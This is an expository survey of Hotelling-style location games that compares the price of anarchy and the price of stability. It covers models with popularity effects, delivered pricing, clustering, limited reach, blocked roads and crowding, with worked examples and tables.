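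The condition also limits how unequal the shares can be. When a is below 1/2, each firm must have at least (1 − 2a)/(2(1 − a)) of the market, since d is at most 1/2. With a = 0.2, each firm has between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. As a approaches zero, both firms' locations approach the centre and their shares approach one half.

Symmetric locations, x and 1 − x, illustrate how many equilibria remain. Equal shares are an equilibrium whenever the distance between the firms is at most a. The unequal shares at the tipping points are also possible when the distance is at most a². One firm can serve everyone when the distance is at most 2a − 1, which requires a to be at least 1/2. The table gives the locations that are furthest apart in each case.

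| Popularity weight a | Equal shares | Unequal shares, both firms with customers | One firm serves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 and 0.52 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.375 and 0.625 | Both at 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

With a = 1/2, the firms at 1/3 and 2/3 are close enough to sustain equal shares but not unequal ones. A firm with a share of 1/6 could move to a point just over 1/2 away from its rival and expect a share of almost 1/3. So the equal split is the only one of the five market equilibria at these locations that belongs to an equilibrium of the whole game.

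Asymmetric locations allow more extreme results. If a is 1/2 and one firm is at the centre, every point on the street is within distance a of that firm. A rival at 0.1 with a tenth of the market stays there because it expects to lose that tenth if it moves.

The set of equilibria can also have gaps. With a = 1/2 and one firm at 0.3, a second firm to its right can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4 or from 0.5 to 0.8, but not at 0.45. On the ordinary street, a layout partway between two equilibria is always another equilibrium.

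### How fear keeps firms apart

Suppose a is 0.2 and the firms are at 0.4 and 0.6, each with half the market. If firm 1 moved to 0.45, its share would rise to 53 per cent in the even-handed outcome, so it still has the usual incentive to move toward the centre. But the firms would then be similar enough for popularity to matter more than distance to every consumer, and firm 1 could end up with no customers. A pessimistic firm considers only that possibility. Moving outward to 0.35 is safe but would reduce firm 1's share to 47 per cent, so if it is pessimistic, it stays at 0.4.

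Fournier and Schröder describe this as firms keeping separate customer bases instead of risking everything in close competition. The same fear can also hold firms together in a poor location. With a = 0.2, it is an equilibrium for both firms to locate at 0.4 and split the market equally. On the ordinary street, either firm could move slightly to the right and get almost 60 per cent. Here, each fears that moving would make its rival the popular one. Pessimism therefore removes firms' reason to move, whether they are apart or together, but gives them no reason to spread out.

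The equilibria with separated firms are less fragile in one respect. If firms at 0.4 and 0.6 share the market equally, a small change in market shares corrects itself, whereas if both firms are at 0.4, a small change grows.

### How much depends on the assumed belief

For the same consumers, firms and street, the equilibria used to calculate the price of anarchy and the price of stability depend on whether the firms are optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. With optimistic firms, neither ratio exists. With neutral firms, there is at most one equilibrium, so the ratios are equal whenever they exist. With pessimistic firms, there are many equilibria, and the ratios can differ because consumers may fare better in some than in others.

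Small differences in expected payoffs can determine which locations are equilibria. When neutral firms stand at 1/3 and 2/3, a firm that moves to 0.4 raises its expected share by only 0.013. Such gains rule out every equilibrium except the centre when firms are neutral, but pessimistic firms ignore them.

The continuum of equilibria also depends on firms expecting the worst outcome only when they consider moving. A firm in equilibrium takes its current share as given, even if the same locations have another market equilibrium in which it gets nothing. If a firm also expected the worst outcome at its current location, there would be no equilibrium for a below 1/2. Firms within distance a of each other would expect a share of zero and want to move away, while firms further apart would want to move closer.

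In *Focality advantage in platform competition*, Halaburda and Yehezkel (2019) call a platform focal if consumers expect it to attract other consumers, and they treat this advantage as a matter of degree. We can treat firms' optimism the same way. Suppose a firm that moves to within distance *a* of its rival expects to win everyone with probability q and to lose everyone otherwise. If q is at most 1/2, the whole continuum of symmetric equilibria with equal shares remains, so it does not require extreme pessimism. If q is higher, each firm needs more than half the market to stay where it is, so no equilibrium exists.

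Multiple equilibria also arise when firms set prices. Grilo, Shy and Thisse (1997), in *Price competition when consumer behavior is characterized by conformity or vanity*, found that strong conformity allows equilibria in which one firm serves everyone and others in which two firms split the market.

Another approach models how consumers reach an outcome. Akerlof, Holden and Rayo (2021), in *Network Externalities and Market Dominance*, start from an "impulse", an initial level of demand that may come from advertising, past sales or a product being the default. Consumers respond to the impulse, then to that response, and so on until demand settles. For firms at 1/3 and 2/3 with a = 1/2, an impulse that gives firm 1 less than 1/6 of the market leaves it with no consumers, one above 5/6 gives it the whole market, and anything in between leads to an equal split.

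This makes the firm's belief a testable claim about consumers. The impulse can also favour one firm. Suppose it always gives firm 1 the whole market. If a is below 1/2, there is no equilibrium, because firm 1 wants to be within a of firm 2 and firm 2 wants to be farther away. If a is 1/2 or more, firm 1 can locate at the centre and serve everyone, because firm 2 cannot get more than a away.

Serfes and Zacharias (2009), in *Location Decisions of Competing Platforms*, assume that when one platform takes the whole market, it is the one closer to the centre. In their model, platforms also set prices and serve two groups, each of which values the size of the other. When this effect is strong, both platforms locate at the centre and one of them serves everyone. If the same rule is applied to Fournier and Schröder's model, with an equal split when the firms are equally central, then for every a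 the only equilibrium has both firms at 1/2. A firm whose rival is off-centre can win everyone by locating near it, on the side closer to the centre, so the fear that kept pessimistic firms apart no longer applies.

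## When is the best equilibrium as good as the planner's choice?

The price of stability is 1 whenever each firm's profit equals the amount it adds to welfare. A firm then gains from a move only if the move also raises welfare, so no firm wants to leave the layout with the highest welfare. This condition holds in games where firms set a separate price for each customer, but not on the fixed-price street, where the price of stability is above 1 because the firms nearest the ends must pair up. The price of stability can also be 1 for a different reason, when consumers are willing to travel further to reach a larger cluster of shops.

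### Profit that equals a firm's contribution

Let W be the welfare that a layout produces, and let W₋ᵢ be the welfare that would remain if firm i closed and the others stayed where they are. Suppose that

profit of firm i = W − W₋ᵢ.

Firm i's own location has no effect on W₋ᵢ. When the firm moves, its profit therefore changes by the same amount as welfare W. This makes W a potential function, a single function of all locations that rises whenever a firm makes a profitable move. In the layout with the highest W, no move can raise W, so no move is profitable and the layout is an equilibrium. It is also the social optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

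The price of anarchy may still be above 1. A layout is an equilibrium if no firm can raise welfare by moving alone, but two firms might be able to raise it by moving together.

Any potential function that has a maximum guarantees an equilibrium, but the function often differs from welfare or social cost. Shah explains in *CSC304 Lecture 4*, from a University of Toronto course, that the player who moves considers only the change in its own cost, while the change in social cost is the sum of the changes for all players.

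On the fixed-price street, a firm can profit by taking customers from a rival without making those customers better off. With a rival at 3/4, a firm that moves from 1/4 to 0.35 raises its market share from 0.5 to 0.55 and raises the social cost from 0.125 to 0.1325.

### Vetta's facility game

Vetta's 2002 paper on valid utility games includes a location game in which profit does equal contribution. Each firm picks one site from those open to it. Serving a customer from a site has a cost, which may depend on the distance, and each customer has a maximum price they will pay. After the firms choose sites, each firm quotes each customer a separate price, and the customer buys from the cheapest firm.

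Suppose a customer values the service at 10, and firm 1 can provide it at a cost of 3 and firm 2 at a cost of 5. Firm 2 cannot charge less than 5 without a loss, so firm 1 wins the customer at a price of 5 and earns 2. Welfare is the value of the service minus the cost of providing it, which is 7 with firm 1 in the market and would be 5 without it. Firm 1 therefore adds 2 to welfare, the same amount it earns. If firm 2 could not serve this customer, firm 1 would charge 10, earn 7 and add 7 to welfare.

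Summed over customers, firm i's profit is W − W₋ᵢ, where W is total welfare and W₋ᵢ is welfare without firm i. Firm i's location doesn't affect W₋ᵢ, so no firm can increase its profit by moving away from the layout that maximizes W, and that layout is therefore an equilibrium. Welfare here includes firms' profits as well as customers' gains, while the measures in the earlier sections count only customers' gains.

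A small example shows that a bad equilibrium can exist beside the good one. Two customers, A and B, each value the service at 1, and serving them costs nothing. Firm 1 can choose a site that serves A or one that serves B. Firm 2 can choose a site that serves A or one that serves nobody.

| Firm 1 serves | Firm 2 serves | Welfare | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
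| A | nobody | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, firm 1 would switch to B |
| B | nobody | 1 | 1 | 0 | No, firm 2 would switch to A |
| B | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the bad equilibrium, firm 1 occupies the only market that firm 2 could serve. Firm 2 would earn nothing by entering, because competition would push the price to zero. Firm 1 earns 1 with either customer, so it has no reason to move. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. The example doesn't depend on firm 1 being indifferent, since if A valued the service at 1.01, firm 1 would strictly prefer to stay and the price of anarchy would be 2.01/1.01, or about 1.99.

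The price of anarchy in games of this kind is at most 2. Let W be the welfare of any equilibrium and W* the welfare of the optimum. Suppose we keep all the equilibrium sites open and add each firm's optimal site in turn, starting with firm 1's. An extra site never lowers welfare, because customers can ignore it, so welfare ends up at W* or more. Together, the additions raise welfare by at least W* − W.

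Now compare each addition with what the firm would earn by moving to that site alone. If firm i moved, its old site would close and none of the other new sites would be open, so its new site would face less competition. A new site adds more when there are fewer alternatives. Each addition is therefore worth no more than firm i could earn by moving, and in equilibrium this is no more than it already earns. It follows that

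W* − W ≤ total profits in equilibrium ≤ W.

The last step holds because profits are only part of welfare, and the rest goes to customers. So W* is at most 2W.

Lecture slides from ICTS, a research centre in Bengaluru, present this as a smoothness argument with λ = 1 and μ = −1, which guarantees at least half of the optimal welfare. The argument works here, unlike on the fixed-price street, because each firm's profit is part of welfare.

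### Delivered pricing

Economists study a closely related game under the name of delivered pricing, in which firms bring the good to the customer and quote a price that includes delivery. If delivery costs one unit of money per unit of distance, the nearer firm wins each customer at a price equal to the other firm's delivery cost. Díaz-Báñez, Heredia and colleagues (2011), in *Finding all pure strategy Nash equilibria in a planar location game*, analyse this game for two firms and customers who buy a fixed amount. They take the social cost to be the total cost of delivery from the nearer firm to each customer, and show that

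firm 1's profit = total delivery cost if firm 2 served everyone − social cost.

Firm 1 cannot influence the first term, so it earns most by choosing the location that minimises the social cost, given where firm 2 is. The same is true of firm 2. Any pair of locations with the lowest social cost is therefore an equilibrium, and the proof works for any way of measuring distance, including distance along a road network. Díaz-Báñez and colleagues credit the two-firm result to Lederer and Thisse (1990) and its extension to more firms on a network to Dorta-González and co-workers (2005).

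On the ordinary street with evenly spread consumers, delivered pricing makes the planner's layout the only equilibrium for two or more firms. A firm between two neighbours minimises the delivery cost by standing halfway between them. A firm next to an end does so when its distance to the end is half its distance to its neighbour. Two firms at the same point undercut each other and earn nothing, so either would move. The firms must therefore stand at the centres of equal segments, as in the planner's layout, and both ratios are 1. This holds even for three firms, which have no equilibrium with fixed prices.

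The table compares three layouts for two firms on the street.

| Locations | Total delivery cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Total paid by consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 and 3/4 | 0.1325 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.4525 |
| Both at 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With fixed prices, firm 1 gains by moving from 1/4 to 0.35, but here the move raises the delivery cost by 0.0075, and firm 1 loses that amount.

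The last column shows that a price of stability of 1 does not make the equilibrium best for consumers. They pay twice as much in the efficient layout as they would if both firms stood at the centre, because distance between the firms weakens competition for each customer. Moving the firms from the centre to the efficient layout lowers delivery costs by 0.125 but raises profits by 0.375. The equilibrium is optimal for a planner who weighs profits and consumer savings equally, but a planner who cared only about consumers would want the firms together.

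Delivered pricing can also have inefficient equilibria when customers live at scattered points. Díaz-Báñez and colleagues place 15 customers in a plane, each buying one unit, and use an algorithm to find every equilibrium for two firms. The equilibria have social costs of 15.54, 15.62 and 17.37, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is about 1.12. In the costliest equilibrium, one firm serves 13 customers from a central location and the other serves two customers at the right-hand edge. The second firm can locate anywhere on the line between its two customers, because their combined distance to it stays the same. Infinitely many equilibria therefore have this cost. Neither firm can lower the total delivery cost by moving alone, but they could lower it by more than a tenth by moving together.

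In equilibrium, each firm must be at the best single location for the customers it serves. The algorithm therefore lists the ways a straight line can divide the customers into two groups, finds the best location for each group, and checks which pairs of locations are stable. In another example, 20 customers form three clusters, and only one of 190 candidate pairs is stable. That equilibrium must be the optimum, since an optimum exists and is always an equilibrium.

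The result depends on customers buying the same amount at any price and on firms having a constant production cost per unit. Díaz-Báñez and colleagues cite work from 1989 and 1994 in which the optimum may not be an equilibrium if either assumption fails. For example, if demand falls as the price rises, a firm's profit no longer matches its contribution.

### Consumers who prefer larger clusters

The price of stability is also 1 in the shopping-mall model of Anshelevich and colleagues, even though each firm's payoff is its market share, as on the ordinary street. Consumers in this model divide the distance to a site by the number of firms there, so one shop 100 metres away is as good for them as two shops together 200 metres away.

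If a site has m firms and serves a share u of the street, the total cost to its consumers is at least u²/(4m), with equality when the site is in the middle of its territory. With n firms in all, the sum of these costs is smallest when each site's territory is proportional to its number of firms. The minimum is 1/(4n), as in the ordinary model, but now any grouping of the firms can achieve it, provided that each group serves a part of the street proportional to its size and is located in the middle of that part. For example, the firms can be evenly spaced, one to a site, or all placed at 1/2.

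The cluster at 1/2 is an equilibrium. For example, if four firms locate there, each serves a quarter of the consumers. If one firm moves to 0.4, consumers use it only if it is less than a third as far away as the other three, which is true only between 0.35 and 0.425. Consumers to the left of 0.35 walk past it to the centre, and its share falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

A firm's best move on its own is to 1/6, where it wins everyone from 0 to 1/4 and again has a share of 0.25. With any number of firms n ≥ 3, the best move away from the centre also gives a share of 1/n, so no firm gains by leaving.

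However, the cluster must be exactly at the centre. Under the cost formula of Anshelevich and colleagues, if the cluster is at a point s to the right of the centre, a firm that moves to s/(n − 1) wins the consumers from 0 to 2s/n, which is more than 1/n. With four firms at 0.55, the firm that moves gets 0.275. They remark that a cluster of all the firms slightly to one side would also be stable, but this contradicts their formula.

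Whether the cluster is really as good as separate shops depends on how much consumers value choice. With 20 firms at the centre, the average consumer travels a quarter of the street, 20 times as far as in the evenly spaced layout. The two layouts are equally good in the model because the cluster gives consumers 20 times as many shops to choose from. If only distance counted, this equilibrium would be 20 times as bad as the optimum.

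### How bad a clustered equilibrium can be

Consumers who walk past a small site to reach a larger one make other equilibria harder to analyse. Consider a street 196.5 units long with 100 shops at point 96 and two at point 194. A consumer at 196 is 100 units from the large cluster and 2 from the pair, so both cost 1 (distance divided by number of shops). Each further unit to the right adds 1/2 to the cost of the pair but only 1/100 to the cost of the cluster, so everyone between 196 and 196.5 walks past the pair to the cluster. This layout is an equilibrium. It follows a construction by Anshelevich and colleagues, who call such a group of consumers a bubble.

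Their main theorem is that the price of anarchy is at most 225/64, or about 3.52. The proof bounds several sources of waste and multiplies the bounds together.

Unequal market shares and off-centre sites can both raise the cost of an equilibrium. A firm can always join another site, and a site that gains a firm never loses consumers. If the site has m firms and serves a share u, the newcomer gets at least u/(m + 1), which is at least half of what each firm there earned before. So in equilibrium no firm earns more than twice as much as another. Within that limit, the cost is highest when a third of the firms earn twice as much as the rest, which raises it by a factor of 9/8. Off-centre sites can raise it by a further factor of 2, because consumers' total cost is twice as high when their site is at one end of its territory as when it is in the middle. Together, the two effects can raise the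 cost by a factor of up to 2 × 9/8 = 9/4.

Bubbles add the remaining factor. In equilibrium, a bubble beside a site is at most a quarter as long as the stretches of street that the site serves. If it were longer, a firm at the site would gain by moving to the edge of the bubble, where it would win the whole bubble and some of its former customers too. The consumers in a bubble pass the nearby site because the distant one costs them less, so the proof can only overstate their cost by pretending that they stop at the nearby site. This lengthens the site's territory by a quarter at most. Cost grows with the square of length, so the factor is (5/4)² = 25/16, and

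25/16 × 9/4 = 225/64.

The true value may be far lower, because the proof takes the worst case of each factor separately. The worst equilibrium that Anshelevich and colleagues have found has a social cost only 65/64 times the optimum. Its four firms sit in pairs at 7/32 and 25/32, slightly further apart than the optimal sites of 1/4 and 3/4, and each firm has a quarter of the consumers. A firm that moved from the left-hand pair to 19/32 would win everyone from 13/32 to 21/32, which is again a quarter. If the pairs were any further apart, the firm would gain by moving, so the layout would no longer be an equilibrium.

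The price of anarchy therefore lies between about 1.02 and 3.52. Raising the lower bound is difficult because it takes a lot of work to confirm that a layout with bubbles is an equilibrium. The results also hold on a circle, but nobody has extended them to road networks or the plane.

The strength of the preference for clusters also matters. Suppose the cost is distance divided by mᵖ, where p = 1 is the model above. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, an equilibrium always exists if p is above 1 but may not if p is below 1, when the game resembles the ordinary street. They expect a stronger preference to lower the price of anarchy but have not proved it. Another open case is when consumers value shops near each other, not only shops at exactly the same point.

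### A game with almost no limit on the worst equilibrium

The worst equilibrium can be bad even when the best one is good. *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025) studies a market in which both buyers and sellers choose locations. Millers sell flour and can set up anywhere. Bakers buy flour, and each can choose only from its own list of locations. A miller's payoff is the number of bakers at its location divided by the number of millers there, and a baker's payoff is the number of millers at its location divided by the number of bakers there. Welfare is the number of bakers who have a miller at their location.

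The price of anarchy equals the number of bakers, the worst possible value, because every equilibrium serves at least one baker. Suppose there are 100 bakers and one miller. Each baker can work in its own village or in a town that all of them can reach. In one equilibrium, everyone is in the town and the miller serves all 100 bakers. In another, every baker stays in its own village and the miller serves one of them. The other 99 have no flour, but none would get any by moving to the town alone, and the miller would find no customers there. In this game, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 100.

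Across all such games, the highest price of stability for a given number of locations and millers is

1 + (q − 1)/(number of millers),

where q is the number of locations or the number of millers, whichever is smaller. This is always below 2. With a single miller it is 1.

The best equilibrium can fall short of the optimum because millers crowd into large markets, where an extra miller earns an equal share even if he adds nothing to the number of bakers served. Suppose there are three millers and three towns. The first town has 31 bakers, the other two have ten each, and no baker can work outside their own town. A planner would put one miller in each town and serve all 51 bakers. But if all three millers are in the first town, each earns 31/3, or about 10.3, and a miller who moved to another town would earn only ten. The only equilibrium therefore has all three in the first town and serves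 31 bakers, so the price of stability is 51/31, or about 1.65.

The loss is limited because a location without a miller cannot have many bakers. Krogmann and colleagues build an equilibrium in which the millers use only locations that the planner would use. If the worst-off miller earns u, every miller serves at least u bakers, and none of the planner's locations left empty can have more than u bakers, or that miller would move there. At most q − 1 of the planner's locations are empty, so the planner serves at most (q − 1)u more bakers than the equilibrium. The equilibrium itself serves at least u times the number of millers.

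Someone who wanted to recommend the best equilibrium might not be able to find it. Krogmann and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard, as is computing the optimum. They also give an algorithm that quickly finds an equilibrium. The optimum serves less than 3.17 times as many bakers as that equilibrium does.

### When the potential is not the social cost

A potential function other than the social cost can still help bound the price of stability if the two never differ by much. Shah applies the method to cost sharing, as in the network design game. If m users share a link that costs c, the link contributes c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) to the potential. A user who joins a link with m users pays c/(m + 1), and the potential rises by the same amount. Users want to pay less, so the network with the lowest potential is an equilibrium.

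With k users, the potential is at least the total cost and at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the total cost. The equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore has a total cost at most that many times the optimum, which proves the upper bound on the price of stability for these games.

A potential may also be largely unrelated to the planner's objective. Moallemi, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of (Concurrent) Block Proposing*, study where to run block proposers, the computers that assemble blocks of transactions for a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Two proposers choose locations and then bid against each other for a trading opportunity whose value depends on news from several sources, such as exchanges in different cities. News takes longer to reach a proposer that is farther from its source.

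News that reaches both proposers at the same time gives neither an advantage. Each proposer's expected profit is proportional to the square root of the amount of news that it receives before its rival, where amount means variance, a measure of how much the news can change the value. For proposer A, this amount is

news that B misses − news that both miss,

where a proposer misses news that arrives too late to affect its bid. Proposer A cannot change what B misses, so it does best by minimising the news that both miss. The formula has the same structure as the one for delivered pricing, with news sources in place of customers. The news that both miss is the sum, over all sources, of the source's importance times its distance from the nearer proposer.

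The negative of this sum is a potential function. A move always changes profit and the potential in the same direction, though the square root makes the amounts differ. Moallemi and colleagues call such a function an ordinal potential. Any pair of locations that minimises the news both miss is therefore an equilibrium. With one source at each end of a line, the only equilibrium has one proposer at each end, however unimportant one of the sources is.

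If a planner wanted to minimise missed news, both ratios would in principle be suitable for that line, but they would be 0/0 because no news is missed at the optimum or in equilibrium. The answer is different if the planner wants to maximise the seller's revenue. The seller receives the expected value of the trading opportunity minus the proposers' expected profits, so revenue is highest when the proposers are at the same place and neither has an advantage. In equilibrium they are at opposite ends, which gives the seller the lowest revenue of any pair of locations.

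A planner might instead want the auction to reveal as much as possible about the value of the opportunity. Suppose the news from the left-hand source has four times the variance of the news from the right, and an outside observer sees the winning bid and the winner's identity but gets all other news with a delay equal to the time it takes to cross the line. In equilibrium, the observer's mean squared error is about 1.30 times the weaker source's variance. The lowest possible error is 1 in the same units, when both proposers are at the stronger source. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are therefore both about 1.30, even though the equilibrium maximises the potential. Separation is the most informative layout only if the stronger source has at most about 2.85 times the variance of the weaker one.

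The rules of the auction can change which locations are equilibria. If bids must also travel to an auctioneer at a fixed point, a proposer at that point receives all news as early as it can be used, so its rival cannot gain an advantage over it from any location. Every layout with at least one proposer beside the auctioneer is then an equilibrium. All these equilibria have the same potential, but the seller's revenue is highest when both proposers are beside the auctioneer and lower when one of them is somewhere that receives less news in time. For the seller, the price of stability is now 1, while the price of anarchy is above 1.

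These results assume that the auction has no minimum price and that the proposers follow one particular bidding equilibrium. Moallemi and colleagues note that other bidding equilibria can keep both proposers at the same location even without a fixed auctioneer. For three or more proposers, Moallemi and colleagues prove under further conditions that no two share a location if there are at least as many sources as proposers. However, they have no potential function for that case and have not shown that an equilibrium exists.

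## What happens when consumers travel only so far or avoid crowds?

On the ordinary street, every consumer buys from the nearest firm, no matter how far away or crowded it is. Dropping either assumption can change which equilibria exist. Three firms, which have no equilibrium on the ordinary street, may have one, and a street with infinitely many equilibria may have only one or none. In several of these models, some consumers buy nothing, so researchers measure efficiency by the number of consumers served instead of the distance they travel.

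### Firms with a limited reach

*Variations on the Hotelling-Downs Model* (Feldman, Fiat and Obraztsova, 2016) gives each firm a reach, a stretch of street of width w centred on its location. Consumers outside every firm's reach buy nothing. Those within reach of several firms choose one of them at random, even if another is closer. The model also describes voters who abstain when no candidate is close to their views and see little difference between those who are close. The planner wants to serve as many consumers as possible.

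Feldman and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for every width and every number of firms, including three. If each firm wants as many customers as possible and consumers are evenly spread, the price of anarchy is 1 for two firms. For three firms it depends on the width. (This study and the others that count customers publish the inverses of the ratios given here.)

| Width of each firm's reach | Price of anarchy with three firms |
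|---|---|
| Up to 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 3w/(w + 1/2) |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/(w + 1/2) |
| 1/2 or more | 1 |

The highest value is 1.2, at a width of 1/3.

With a width of 0.4, firms at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 serve everyone, and this layout is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has firms at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, which leaves the first tenth of the street unserved. The firm at 0.3 has 0.4 of the consumers to itself, the most any firm can have. The other two share most of their customers and earn 0.25 each. Either could move to 0.2 and win the unserved tenth, but it would share the next 0.3 with the first firm and still earn 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the price of stability is 1.

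With more than three firms, every equilibrium serves everyone if the firms' widths add up to more than 2. Some consumer is then within reach of at least three firms. All the customers of the middle one are also within reach of one of the other two, so it earns at most w/2. Suppose part of the street is unserved. In equilibrium, a firm beside the unserved part cannot overlap another firm, because it would gain by sliding away from the overlap. The middle firm could therefore move to the unserved part, share the rest of its reach with only one rival at any point, and earn more than w/2, so the layout is not an equilibrium.

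The outcome is worse if only the firm with the most customers earns anything, as in an election. Two firms at the same point then tie, and neither can get more customers than the other by moving. The price of anarchy is 2 for widths up to 1/2 and 1/w for larger widths. The price of stability is still 1, because the firms also tie when they stand apart. Even with seven or more firms, the price of anarchy is at least 1.11 at a width of 0.4, whereas firms that wanted as many customers as possible would serve everyone. Feldman and colleagues suggest that talent show organizers who want many styles of music should pay performers for each vote instead of awarding a single prize.

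### Limited reach with unevenly spread consumers

Shen and Wang (2017), in *Hotelling-Downs Model with Limited Attraction*, allow any distribution of consumers and let firms attract consumers over regions of different widths. They use a potential function to prove that an equilibrium still exists when firms want as many customers as possible. In this function, a consumer within reach of m firms counts for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. When a firm moves within reach of a consumer whom m others already reach, it gains a 1/(m + 1) chance of winning that consumer, and the potential rises by the same amount. The layout with the highest potential is therefore an equilibrium.

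If consumers are evenly spread and all widths are equal, the layout that maximizes the potential also serves as many consumers as possible. If it left some consumers unserved while two firms overlapped elsewhere, sliding the firms between the gap and the overlap slightly toward the gap would serve more consumers and reduce only the overlap, so the potential would rise. The layout therefore cannot have both an overlap and unserved consumers, and the price of stability is 1 for every width and every number of firms.

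With an uneven distribution, the price of stability can be almost as high as the price of anarchy. Shen and Wang prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 and give an example that approaches this bound. In the ten-firm case, each firm has a width of 0.1. The first tenth of the street holds 10/19 of the consumers, and each of the other nine tenths holds 1/19. If all ten firms stand in the middle of the first tenth, each earns 1/19, the same as it would earn alone in any other tenth. This equilibrium serves 10/19 of the consumers, while the planner would serve everyone, so the price of anarchy is 1.9.

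The best equilibrium has nine firms in the crowded tenth and one elsewhere, and it serves 11/19 of the consumers, only slightly more than the worst. If a second firm left the crowded tenth, either of the two firms outside could earn more by returning. The price of stability is therefore 19/11, or about 1.73. In the same example with n firms, the price of anarchy is (2n − 1)/n and the price of stability is (2n − 1)/(n + 1), so both approach 2 as n grows.

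Shen and Wang prove that, for any distribution of consumers, the fraction left unserved in equilibrium is at most 1/(1 + the sum of the firms' widths), so greater reach lowers the maximum loss. If the widths add up to 9, for example, every equilibrium serves at least 90 per cent of consumers.

### Consumers with different limits

In these models, each firm attracts consumers only within a limited distance, and consumers may choose a distant firm over a nearer one. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (Cohen and Peleg, 2019) instead gives each consumer a random tolerance, the greatest distance they will travel. Consumers use the nearest firm if it is within their tolerance, and otherwise use none.

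For a wide class of tolerance distributions, a game with three or more firms has at most one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability whenever an equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium, no two firms share a point, the gaps between neighbours are all equal, and the two end stretches are equal.

When the distance consumers will tolerate travelling is random, a firm between two neighbours is no longer indifferent about where it stands. Doubling the gap on one side less than doubles what the firm earns from it, because fewer consumers will travel the extra distance. The firm therefore does best exactly halfway between its neighbours.

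Whether an equilibrium exists depends on how consumers' tolerance for travel is distributed. If tolerance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an equilibrium exists only when there are two firms, and both locate at the centre. They serve 75 per cent of consumers, while a planner could serve 87.5 per cent, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 7/6.

If tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, in which short tolerances are the most common, three or more firms have an equilibrium when

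λ ≥ ln 4 + 3n ln(4/3), or about 1.39 + 0.86n.

(Cohen and Peleg print 1.24 instead of 0.86 because of an error in an exponent.) Three firms therefore have an equilibrium only if the average tolerance is at most about a quarter of the street. Cohen and Peleg do not calculate the ratios, but one can derive them from the layout. Counting consumers served, both ratios are

n(1 − p) / (n − (n − 1/2) × 2^(1/n) × p), where p = e^(−λ/(2n)).

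For three firms this is about 1.06 at the lowest λ that allows an equilibrium, and it approaches 1 as λ grows. When consumers will travel only short distances, an end firm that moves toward the middle loses some of the consumers behind it.

### Roads that may be blocked

A blocked road can also cut consumers off from a firm. In the first study of this kind, Avin and colleagues allowed at most one break, at a random point on the street. They found that the equilibria correspond one to one with those of the ordinary street, but with the firms slightly closer to the centre. With four firms, the pairs move from 1/4 and 3/4 toward about 0.27 and 0.73 as a break becomes certain. There are still multiple equilibria because a single break does not change the average value of a gap between firms. The two firms beside a gap still expect half its length each, so the firms in the middle remain indifferent.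 If firms may fail instead of the street, no equilibrium exists with three or more firms.

In *Hotelling Games with Multiple Line Faults*, Cohen and Peleg (2019) let the street break at any number of points, independently and with an average of λ breaks over its whole length. Each firm maximises its expected market share. The game is mathematically equivalent to one in which the distance each consumer will travel is exponentially distributed, with independent limits to the left and right.

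Two firms always have one equilibrium. They share the centre until λ exceeds about 1.39, and then they separate. For three or more firms, an equilibrium exists only if

λ ≥ 0.588n + 1.049 (approximately),

and it is then unique. Three firms need an average of at least 2.81 breaks. At that rate they stand at about 0.29, 0.5 and 0.71. So a small risk of breaks removes all the equilibria that four or more firms have on the ordinary street, and a large enough risk creates a new one.

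Let H be the distance from each end of the street to the nearest firm and M the gap between neighbours. If no break actually occurs, consumers' total travel in equilibrium is H² + (n − 1)M²/4. The optimum is 1/(4n), so

price of anarchy = price of stability = 4n(H² + (n − 1)M²/4).

Cohen and Peleg give half this value because they take the optimum to be 1/(2n). The table uses the corrected formula. "Lowest ratio" is the value at the break rate that maximizes M, about 15 breaks for four firms and 35 for ten.

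| Firms | Fewest breaks, on average, for an equilibrium | Both ratios at that rate | Lowest ratio | Price of stability without breaks | Price of anarchy without breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.81 | 1.28 | 1.05 | none | none |
| 4 | 3.40 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.58 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 12.81 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 |

The ratio rises again at still higher break rates. As λ grows without limit, H and M become equal and the ratio approaches n(n + 3)/(n + 1)², which is 1.12 for four firms.

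These figures describe days without breaks, which are rare at such rates. With four firms and an average of 3.4 breaks, only about 3 per cent of days have none. On the other days, some consumers cannot reach any firm. Cohen and Peleg treat this as far worse than a long walk, so they also compare the fraction of consumers cut off. For 4, 8 and 15 firms, they calculate that once breaks are frequent enough, the new equilibrium leaves fewer consumers cut off than any equilibrium of the ordinary game, and nearly as few as possible. The best ordinary equilibrium has a pair of firms at each end, so it leaves about as many consumers cut off as a planner's layout with two fewer firms.

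### Consumers who avoid queues

Crowding is the opposite of popularity, because a firm becomes less attractive as its market share grows. Kohlberg introduced a model of this kind in 1983. Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues (2019), in *From Hotelling to Load Balancing*, write a consumer's cost as

(1 − α) × distance to the firm + α × the firm's market share.

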